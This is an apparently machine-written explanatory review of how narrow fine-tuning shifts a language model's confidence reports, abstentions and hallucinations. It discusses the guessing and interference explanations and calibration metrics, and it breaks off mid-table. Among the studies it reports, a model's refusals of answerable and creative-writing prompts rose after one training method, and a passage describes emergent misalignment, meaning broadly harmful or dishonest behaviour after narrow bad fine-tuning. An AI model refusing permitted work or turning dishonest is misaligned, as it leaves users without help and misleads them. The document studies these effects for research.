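# How narrow fine-tuning shifts a language model's uncertainty reports in unrelated domains

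## How a model reports uncertainty, and how a shift is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its answers often include some sign of how far to trust them, such as a percentage, "probably" or "I don't know". Developers often train a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples to teach it a task or a body of facts. This extra training can change how sure the model sounds on subjects the examples didn't cover, and how often it says it doesn't know or states something false.

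In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, on roughly 3,600 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points. When the prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, the scores matched the results less closely than before training. The mean squared difference between confidence and outcome rose by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale.

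The model was not fine-tuned on misconceptions or on confidence. It may have lost facts, or it may have kept them but become worse at estimating which ones it has. Or its estimates may be as good as before, but its reports may no longer reflect them accurately. These faults have different remedies, and most of the usual measurements do not distinguish between them.

### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It is narrow when the dataset covers one task, one subject or one kind of answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the large collection of numbers that holds everything it has learned. No block of weights is used only for biographies of authors, for example, so a change that improves those biographies can also alter the model's other behavior.

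Supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, trains on example answers. For each prompt $x$ and example answer $y$, the training procedure computes a loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss has no term for whether the model could have produced the answer beforehand, and none for how sure it ought to sound. If every example is a flat assertion, training makes flat assertions more probable. Prashant and colleagues also derive a ceiling on how much a single step can raise the loss on older tasks. Its leading term is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning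 rate (the size of the step) and $\mathcal{L}$ is the current loss. So the steps with the most room to do damage come early, while the new material is still improbable to the model. The ceiling does not tell us which abilities suffer, or whether the damage comes anywhere near it.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a later variant, a layer that used to compute $\theta_0 x$ now computes

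$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x,$$

where $\theta_A$ has only $r$ rows and $\theta_B$ only $r$ columns. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank $r$ of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, put the saving at up to 10,000-fold for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training starts with $\theta_B$ at zero, so the model begins exactly where it was, and developers can add the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ to the original weights afterwards. Training few numbers does not guarantee small side effects, though. When Prashant and colleagues repeated the invented-authors experiment with LoRA, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 16.4 points, slightly more than with standard fine-tuning.

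### Three signals of uncertainty

There are at least three places to look for a model's confidence (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is a product,

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token, given the question and the tokens already written. Because long answers have small products, researchers often take the $T$-th root. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68 and an average, in this sense, of 0.88. The figure reflects the wording as well as the fact, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" have different probabilities.

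Stated confidence is the degree of certainty a model writes out, either as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain". Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the information or the question has no answer. Stated confidence, abstentions and hedges are all uncertainty reports because a user can read them, whereas token probabilities are hidden unless someone extracts them.

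The signals often disagree, even in models without narrow fine-tuning. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured stated confidence and token probability in four models on 1,000 four-option factual questions. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. Abstention is also a poor guide to what a model could have answered. Without the option to decline, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With the option and a prompt urging caution, it declined 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. It must therefore have declined at least 200 questions that it had answered correctly without the option.

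A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to send the answer to a user or withhold it. For four models on two benchmarks, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence predicted the later decision considerably better than it predicted correctness. If the same holds after fine-tuning, training that makes a model more willing to commit to its answers could raise its stated confidence without changing what it knows.

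A model can also assign high probabilities to its tokens when it doesn't know the answer. In Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the most confident wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B had an average token probability of about 0.95. Refusals also had high probabilities, since "I don't have that information" is predictable text. A researcher who averaged token probabilities over all outputs would count an admission of ignorance as confidence.

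The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on a rule that told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Comparing abstention before and after fine-tuning therefore requires identical prompts, and even then the size of the change may be specific to that prompt.

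### Three measures and what they miss

For each question, every standard measure uses a confidence $\hat{p}_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

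$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$. ECE depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups. A more serious weakness is that a model can get a perfect score without distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If it states 78% confidence in every answer and gets 78% of them right, its ECE is zero, but the stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

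The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. On average, the score is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies, so a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. But the score combines accuracy, calibration and the ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so you can't tell from a rise alone which of them got worse.

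AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{p}(\text{right}) > \hat{p}(\text{wrong})\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(\hat{p}(\text{right}) = \hat{p}(\text{wrong})\bigr).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means the model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that moves from stating 60% and 80% to stating 90% and 99% on the same answers keeps the same AUROC, even if the new numbers are misleading.

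Calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions within one experiment, so whether fine-tuning appears to help can depend on which one is reported. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence more accurately on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, then tested it on TruthfulQA. Discrimination (AUROC) improved from 0.67 to 0.73, while calibration error (ECE) worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

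The word "calibration" can also mislead. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning worsened "calibration" in 112 of 216 combinations of task, model and confidence score, and improved it in 104. However, it measures how well confidence separates good outputs from poor ones, which is closer to discrimination, and it tests models only on the tasks they were tuned on. The choice of score also matters, because after tuning, scores based on token probability tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement between repeated answers tended to become underconfident.

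### One hundred unrelated questions

Different faults can produce similar numbers, as a made-up example shows. Before being fine-tuned, a model answers 100 questions unrelated to the fine-tuning. It states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 78 right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 percentage points and the Brier score is 0.172.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 78 out of 100 right. If fine-tuning makes it forget some facts, it might still state 80% but get only 65 right, which raises the gap between confidence and accuracy to 15 points and the Brier score to 0.250. If fine-tuning instead raises its stated confidence to 95% without making it forget anything, it still gets 78 right, but the gap is 17 points and the Brier score is about 0.20. The gaps are similar, although the model lost knowledge only in the first case. AUROC doesn't distinguish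 the two cases either, because it equals 0.5 whenever a model gives every answer the same confidence.

A second model starts out more cautious. It declines 20 of the 100 questions and answers the other 80, getting 62 right and 18 wrong. After fine-tuning it answers all 100, getting 66 right and 34 wrong. If its answers to the original 80 have not changed, it got 4 of the 20 questions it used to decline right and 16 wrong. In that case it has lost no knowledge and gives more right answers than before, but its false statements have nearly doubled. The table assumes that this model also states 80% confidence in every answer.

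| Case | Stated confidence | Answered | Right | Wrong | Gap (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before tuning | 80% | 100 | 78 | 22 | 2 | 0.172 |
| First model, facts forgotten | 80% | 100 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 0.250 |
| First model, confidence inflated | 95% | 100 | 78 | 22 | 17 | 0.20 |
| Cautious model, before tuning | 80% | 80 | 62 | 18 | 2.5 | 0.175 |
| Cautious model, stops declining | 80% | 100 | 66 | 34 | 14 | 0.244 |

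After tuning, the model that lost knowledge and the model that stopped declining questions look almost the same. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which questions the cautious model declined before tuning, and ideally should have made it answer them anyway at that point.

When confidence is the same on every question, the Brier score splits neatly. With accuracy $a$ and confidence $c$,

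$$\text{BS} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2.$$

The first term depends only on accuracy and the second on the gap. For Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on invented authors, a rough check is possible. If the model stated about 90% confidence throughout, losing 13.9 points of accuracy would raise the Brier score by about 11 points, most of the observed 14.7. The main fault would then be lost accuracy without a matching fall in confidence. But Prashant and colleagues also tried a gentler training schedule, which takes smaller steps while the loss is high. The model learned the invented authors equally well and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, yet its Brier score still rose by 9.1. Lost accuracy would explain about 2 of those points, and the rest would have to come from changes in the confidence scores. This estimate is rough because it treats confidence as uniform and assumes the same accuracy with and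 without the confidence request, but it suggests that one fine-tune can produce both faults at once.

Neither version of the experiment could detect a change in abstention, because the confidence prompt demanded one of four letters.

### What counts as unrelated

"Unrelated" domains can be close to the training data or far from it. For a model tuned on the birthplaces of invented authors, the nearest test asks for the birthplaces of other authors. Progressively more distant tests cover other relations, such as which prizes an author won, then other subjects, such as rivers or medicines, and then other tasks, such as translating a paragraph or writing code. Tests can also change how the model reports confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested their models on new questions from the training subjects, then on medicine, law and misconceptions, and finally on a different exercise, in which the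 model picks which of two questions it is more likely to get right. A result at one distance is weak evidence about the next. TruthfulQA covers very different subjects from the invented-author training, but both consist of short factual questions, so it is only a moderately distant test.

Test sets also need cleaning, because a broad benchmark can contain items from the tuned subject. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) study emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful or dishonest behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They sort every test item into one of 15 subject categories and remove the items whose category matches the training data. For a model tuned on insecure code, for example, they remove requests for malware. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, they drop that behaviour for that dataset.

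### Why a matched control is needed

Comparing the tuned model with its untuned original is not enough, because any fine-tuning changes things that have little to do with what the examples teach. After Qwen3-4B was trained on the invented authors, its average output on an instruction-following test fell from about 1,720 characters to 570. A model that gives shorter answers may also drop its hedges, whatever its training examples were about.

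One way to deal with this is a matched control, a second copy of the model fine-tuned in the same way on the same prompts but with good answers instead of bad ones. Domingues and colleagues built controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, keeping the settings and random seed identical. The controls barely shifted, which suggests that the bad answers caused the shift in the other models. But they ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so their results do not show how much a repeat run would differ.

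Even with a good control, the measured shift depends on which answers are counted. Domingues and colleagues measure hallucination (false statements presented as fact) as a share of the answers a model gives, excluding refusals. A model that only stops declining hard questions, like the cautious one in the example, would score worse on this measure even though it had lost no knowledge. For this reason, they also report refusal rates and general ability. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest overall shift towards bad behaviour, also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may come from reduced ability.

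In a study of new facts, the equivalent control is to train on questions the model can already answer correctly, which requires sorting facts into known and unknown beforehand. Prashant and colleagues had no such control because they aimed to compare training methods. They also tuned the same model on two other datasets, and its Brier score rose by 1.4 points after training on chemistry questions and by 6.2 points after training on instructions in Galician. Further training alone therefore probably does not account for the full 14.7-point rise. But the datasets differ in format and language as well as in how new their content was, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the invented facts.

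### The rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for shifts like these. Training on answers the model could not have produced itself may teach it to guess when it lacks the relevant knowledge. New facts may interfere with similar stored facts by overwriting them, which lowers accuracy without changing confidence. Bad examples in one area may change the model's character, making its answers careless or dishonest in general. Ordinary fine-tuning may also inflate confidence whatever the examples contain, because it keeps pushing the probability of the example answers towards 1. Finally, if reporting confidence is a separate skill, training it on one subject could improve or worsen the reports on others.

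## The view that training on unfamiliar facts teaches guessing

One explanation for these shifts is that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. On this view, even if every training answer is true, the model learns to answer questions without knowing the answer, and then does the same on other subjects.

### The argument

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the argument widely known in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads the graph and produces words. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi", a model whose graph already contains that fact learns to output facts from the graph. But if the example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo", the model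 learns to guess when the film isn't in its graph.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some training answers state facts the model lacks. The people who write the examples can't prevent this, because they don't know what the model knows.
2. The loss rewards these answers anyway, since it has no term for what the model knew beforehand.
3. The model can lower the loss by memorising the particular fact, or by becoming readier to produce an answer of the right kind. Only the readiness carries over to other questions.
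4. After training, the model therefore answers whether or not it knows.

A made-up example shows why guessing lowers the loss. A model has no information about which city a minor singer comes from. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over 40 cities, so the right city gets 1% and the loss is 4.6. If training only stops the model from declining, each city gets 2.5% and the loss falls to 3.7, even though the model has learned nothing about the singer.

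Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out Schulman's argument in writing and described its limits. The argument covers only questions that draw on the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't apply to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg sees little harm if the model simply memorises the answer. The problem arises when the model generalises from the example, as developers hope it will. Training can also cause the opposite error, since a model trained to copy another model's replies may learn to decline questions that it could have answered but the other model couldn't.

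An earlier and more general version appears in Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Suppose a person has some piece of information $h$ and acts on it, and a model learns to imitate the action $x$ without having $h$. The best the model can do is match the overall pattern of actions,

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each value, and then acting as if that value had been observed. The model therefore answers as confidently as the person does, but without the person's information about $h$.

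Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's post. One wrote that the picture of a fixed graph suits fine-tuning that changes only the last layers, but that training every weight may add the missing fact to the model's store, as the original training did. Another pointed to OpenAI's published tests of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which the supervised fine-tuned version hallucinated less than either the base model or the version trained with reinforcement learning. But that comparison didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar training content. Testing the argument requires an experiment that varies only the share of unfamiliar facts.

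### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?"

To find out what the model already knew, the researchers paired each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they took one greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

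| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
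| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" label appears mostly accurate. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference text exactly, which could make a known fact look unknown. But when Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong. The tuned models also got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, whichever category they were trained on.

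The training sets differed only in their share of unknown facts. Each had 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations (kinds of fact, such as birthplace or record label). No person, place or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared this end point, which they call convergence, with early stopping, which uses the model from the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

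### What happened as the model learned the unknown facts

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping it had learned most of the known facts in its training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed test accuracy at that stage.

The harm appeared later in training. By convergence, models trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts did worse than models trained on the same data without the unknown facts, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Models trained only on known facts got very little worse between early stopping and convergence, so the extra epochs alone can't explain the damage.

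The contrast is clearest when a training set contains a single category. All figures below are test accuracy in percent.

| Training facts | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, convergence | All questions, early stopping | All questions, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 | 98.4 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 98.4 | 97.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 95.0 | 73.5 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
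| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 25.8 |

When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known questions, which it had answered correctly after all ten sets of examples before tuning, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on weakly known facts also lowered this accuracy, though by less. The best training set contained facts the model only half knew, probably because training on them helped it answer similar test questions.

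Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Leaving out unknown facts may not protect everything the model already knows. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train Qwen2-7B on maybe-known facts alone. About 21% of the highly known facts dropped to a lower category, compared with 14% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of these changes are noise, because one wrong greedy answer out of ten moves a fact down a category.

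### Relations the model never trained on

To put a size on the effect, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line model to the results after each epoch:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}}\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}}\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. They fitted it once for new questions about the 12 trained relations and once for questions about seven relations absent from the training data.

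| Test questions | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_{\text{kn}}$ | $\beta_{\text{unk}}$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trained relations | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| 7 untrained relations | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

If half the training examples are unknown facts and the model learns all of them, the predicted drop is 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points, on the trained relations and 1.5 points on the untrained ones. The predicted drops are larger, at 7.8 and 3.1 points, if the comparison is with a training set where that half consisted of known facts, also fully learned, because the model then also misses the benefit of the known examples.

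The fit has an $R^2$ close to 1, but that doesn't establish a cause. The number of unknown facts learned rises with training time, so the coefficient could also reflect other effects of long training. The comparison with training sets without the unknown facts is better causal evidence. The fit also seems to underestimate the loss of accuracy in the extreme case. For a model that has learned only unknown facts, it predicts 28.6% accuracy on the trained relations, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

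Gekhman and colleagues take the spread to untrained relations as support for the guessing explanation. Learning where an obscure town lies shouldn't disturb the memory of who founded a company, but a habit of answering without grounds would affect both. This evidence is weakened by the fact that both memories depend on the same weights, so a change that stores one fact could damage the other. The untrained relations were also fairly similar to the trained ones. The researchers dropped five relations for being too similar, but they kept "Who founded it?" in the test although "Where was it founded?" was in the training set, and all the questions ask for a short fact about a named thing. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar spread in open models, from invented biographies to real-world questions.

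### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

If a model learns how to guess from the unfamiliar examples in its training data, then different answers to those examples should produce different guesses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They reason that a model which can't work out the answers to unfamiliar examples can still reduce its total loss by giving all of them the same distribution of answers:

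$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the training answer to example $i$. They call this a "blind guess", because it ignores the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers found in the unfamiliar examples.

They first used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new but familiar questions, the tuned model gave the right letter a higher probability than the others. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved towards half B and half C. A second model, whose unfamiliar examples used all four letters equally, moved towards an even spread.

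Next they trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it answered wrongly more often as test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So for a model to learn to abstain on unfamiliar questions, the refusals in its training data have to fall on questions it can't answer, and their number alone isn't enough.

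Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on a training set with 50% unknown facts. The table shows results at convergence. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from their reported accuracy and answer rate.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 100% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | 55.6% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

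Relabelling cut wrong answers by about two thirds and right answers by about 4 points. It also removed most of the damage from long training, since accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% both at early stopping and at convergence.

Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, in which the model is scored on the answers it produces. Kang and colleagues found that this works only if the scores discourage guessing. They gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $5p - 3$ on average. If abstaining scores 0, it beats guessing whenever $p$ is below 60%, and the trained model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was never worse than abstaining, and the model guessed.

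The same weakness can affect the reward model, a second model that supplies the scores when no one can check every answer. A reward model trained on another model's writing scored unfamiliar claims too high. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53%. The share reached 64% with a reward model trained to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

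These experiments give direct evidence that unfamiliar training examples affect what a model does when it doesn't know an answer. But Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same source as the training questions, so we can't tell from the results whether the behaviour extends to unrelated subjects.

### Training only on what the model knows

If unfamiliar facts teach guessing, removing them from ordinary training data should make a model more reliable. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know* by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 3,468 exchanges from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. This data was broad, unlike the narrow sets of facts in the earlier experiments.

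Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training reply into claims. For every claim that requires knowledge, a stronger model writes five questions, and the untuned Qwen model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. This removed about 21% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 replies into refusals.

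Becker and colleagues then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They also tested UNIT-cut, an existing method that removes claims the untuned model assigns a low probability. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other figures.

| Biographies | Standard fine-tuning | UNIT-cut | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 3 | 252 |
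| Supported claims | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 6,100 | about 2,000 |
| Share supported | 36.0% | 45.1% | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also about half of the supported ones. UNIT-cut removed fewer unsupported claims, but it kept almost all of the supported ones and didn't increase refusals. This suggests that the content of the training answers matters even when the model isn't learning to decline. On a second test covering 500 entities of many kinds, the share of supported claims was 76.6% with standard fine-tuning, 81.2% with UNIT-cut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. Training on the untuned model's own replies didn't help, probably because those replies already contained false claims.

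Much of Recall Rewrite's gain depends on the 302 refusals in its training data. With only 100 refusals, the model refused to write 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%.

In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues separated the effect of the refusals from that of the facts. They kept the same prompts and the same numbers of ordinary replies (1,777) and refusals (302), and varied only how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in the ordinary replies were known. When all of them were known, the model refused to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. When half were known, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When none were known, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported.

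This is probably the best evidence for the guessing explanation, because it measures abstention itself. The training data contained the same number of refusals each time, but the model almost stopped refusing once the ordinary replies included unfamiliar facts. The result resembles that of Kang and colleagues' third TriviaQA model. If a model is trained on confident answers about unfamiliar facts, refusals no longer mark the limits of its knowledge. Reply length remains uncontrolled, as the replies with no known claims averaged 12.6 claims instead of 16.5.

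Becker and colleagues also tested refusals on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, ask about an invented concept, or are real questions with some nouns replaced by invented ones. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of refused questions that are unanswerable. The last column follows from recall and precision. Each cell gives the result for standard fine-tuning first, then the result for Recall Rewrite.

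| Type of question | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 56.6% → 64.1% | 83.1% → 74.0% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 43.9% → 66.3% | 79.0% → 71.4% | 12% → 27% |
| Replaced nouns | 50.7% → 79.1% | 67.7% → 62.6% | 24% → 47% |

Recall rose for invented concepts, replaced nouns and false premises, but the model also refused about twice as many questions that it should have answered. Its overall accuracy at separating questions it should refuse from those it should answer rose by 3.8 points for invented concepts and 2.6 for replaced nouns, and fell by 1.8 for false premises. The training therefore mostly made the model refuse more often, with a smaller improvement in which questions it refused. The model also refused tasks where no fact was missing. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative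 writing.

### Accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues measure lost accuracy and treat it as a proxy for hallucination. This is reasonable in their setup because the training data doesn't contain the test answers, so a model that scores lower than another must be failing on questions it could previously answer correctly. The models also always answered, so each failure is a false statement.

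A model may answer a known question falsely because it has lost the fact, or because it still holds the fact but fails to use it. Gekhman and colleagues count these cases together. The guessing argument most directly predicts a change on questions the model can't answer and would once have declined, but the largest measured effect was on questions it could answer. Guessing can explain that effect only if the habit is strong enough to displace recall, which is a further assumption. Kaplan and colleagues have since challenged this explanation using invented names, finding that the damage depends on how closely the new names resemble familiar ones.

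The experiment also did not measure confidence, either stated or read from token probabilities, so the model that fell to 55.8% may have given its new errors a high or low probability. A model can guess more often and still be well calibrated if it gives its guesses a suitably low probability, and there is later evidence that training on unknown facts can improve calibration. Kang and colleagues did record token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and on average these became more evenly spread as the questions became less familiar.

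## The view that new facts overwrite similar old ones

Learning new facts during fine-tuning may disturb the facts a model already knew, an effect researchers call interference. On this view, a model that then answers a familiar question wrongly does so because it can no longer retrieve the right answer, not because it has learned to guess.

### Invented people in a small model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied interference in a small transformer with 44 million parameters. To control which facts it saw, they trained it from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They measured the probabilities the model gave to the words of each attribute, not its stated confidence.

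As the model began to recall these people's attributes, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in its training data. A model with no information about someone should spread its probability over birthplaces according to how common they are, and early in training this one did. Once it had learned some individual facts, it assigned high probabilities to wrong birthplaces for unfamiliar people, though not as high as the probabilities it assigned for people in its training data. This happened before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can't be the only source of confident errors.

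The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, and it fell further with more new people. Mixing some of the original biographies back in, called replay, reduced the final loss of recall but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people the model had already been trained on but recalled poorly didn't cause this collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

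The damage seems to be in the stored associations. The model's attention patterns, which control what earlier words it draws on for each prediction, barely changed. A tiny network with no attention at all, trained to match 8,192 random keys to answers, collapsed in the same way. This is less clear in larger models, where Dang and colleagues found that learning new facts reduced attention to the names in a question, and that errors spread more through shared wording than through related meaning.

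### Known facts suffer when the model learns unknown ones

Kaplan and colleagues recreated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment to test whether forgetting could explain its results. They trained a model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds: the country a place is in, the capital of a country, the language of a creative work, and the country of origin of a creative work. They then tested the model on held-out highly known facts of the same four kinds. The test facts were therefore similar to the training data, and the test measured only accuracy.

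In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points.

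Kaplan and colleagues also tested facts that the model had known less firmly. The figures are approximate accuracies in percent.

| Held-out facts | Before tuning | Tuned on known and unknown facts | Tuned on known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
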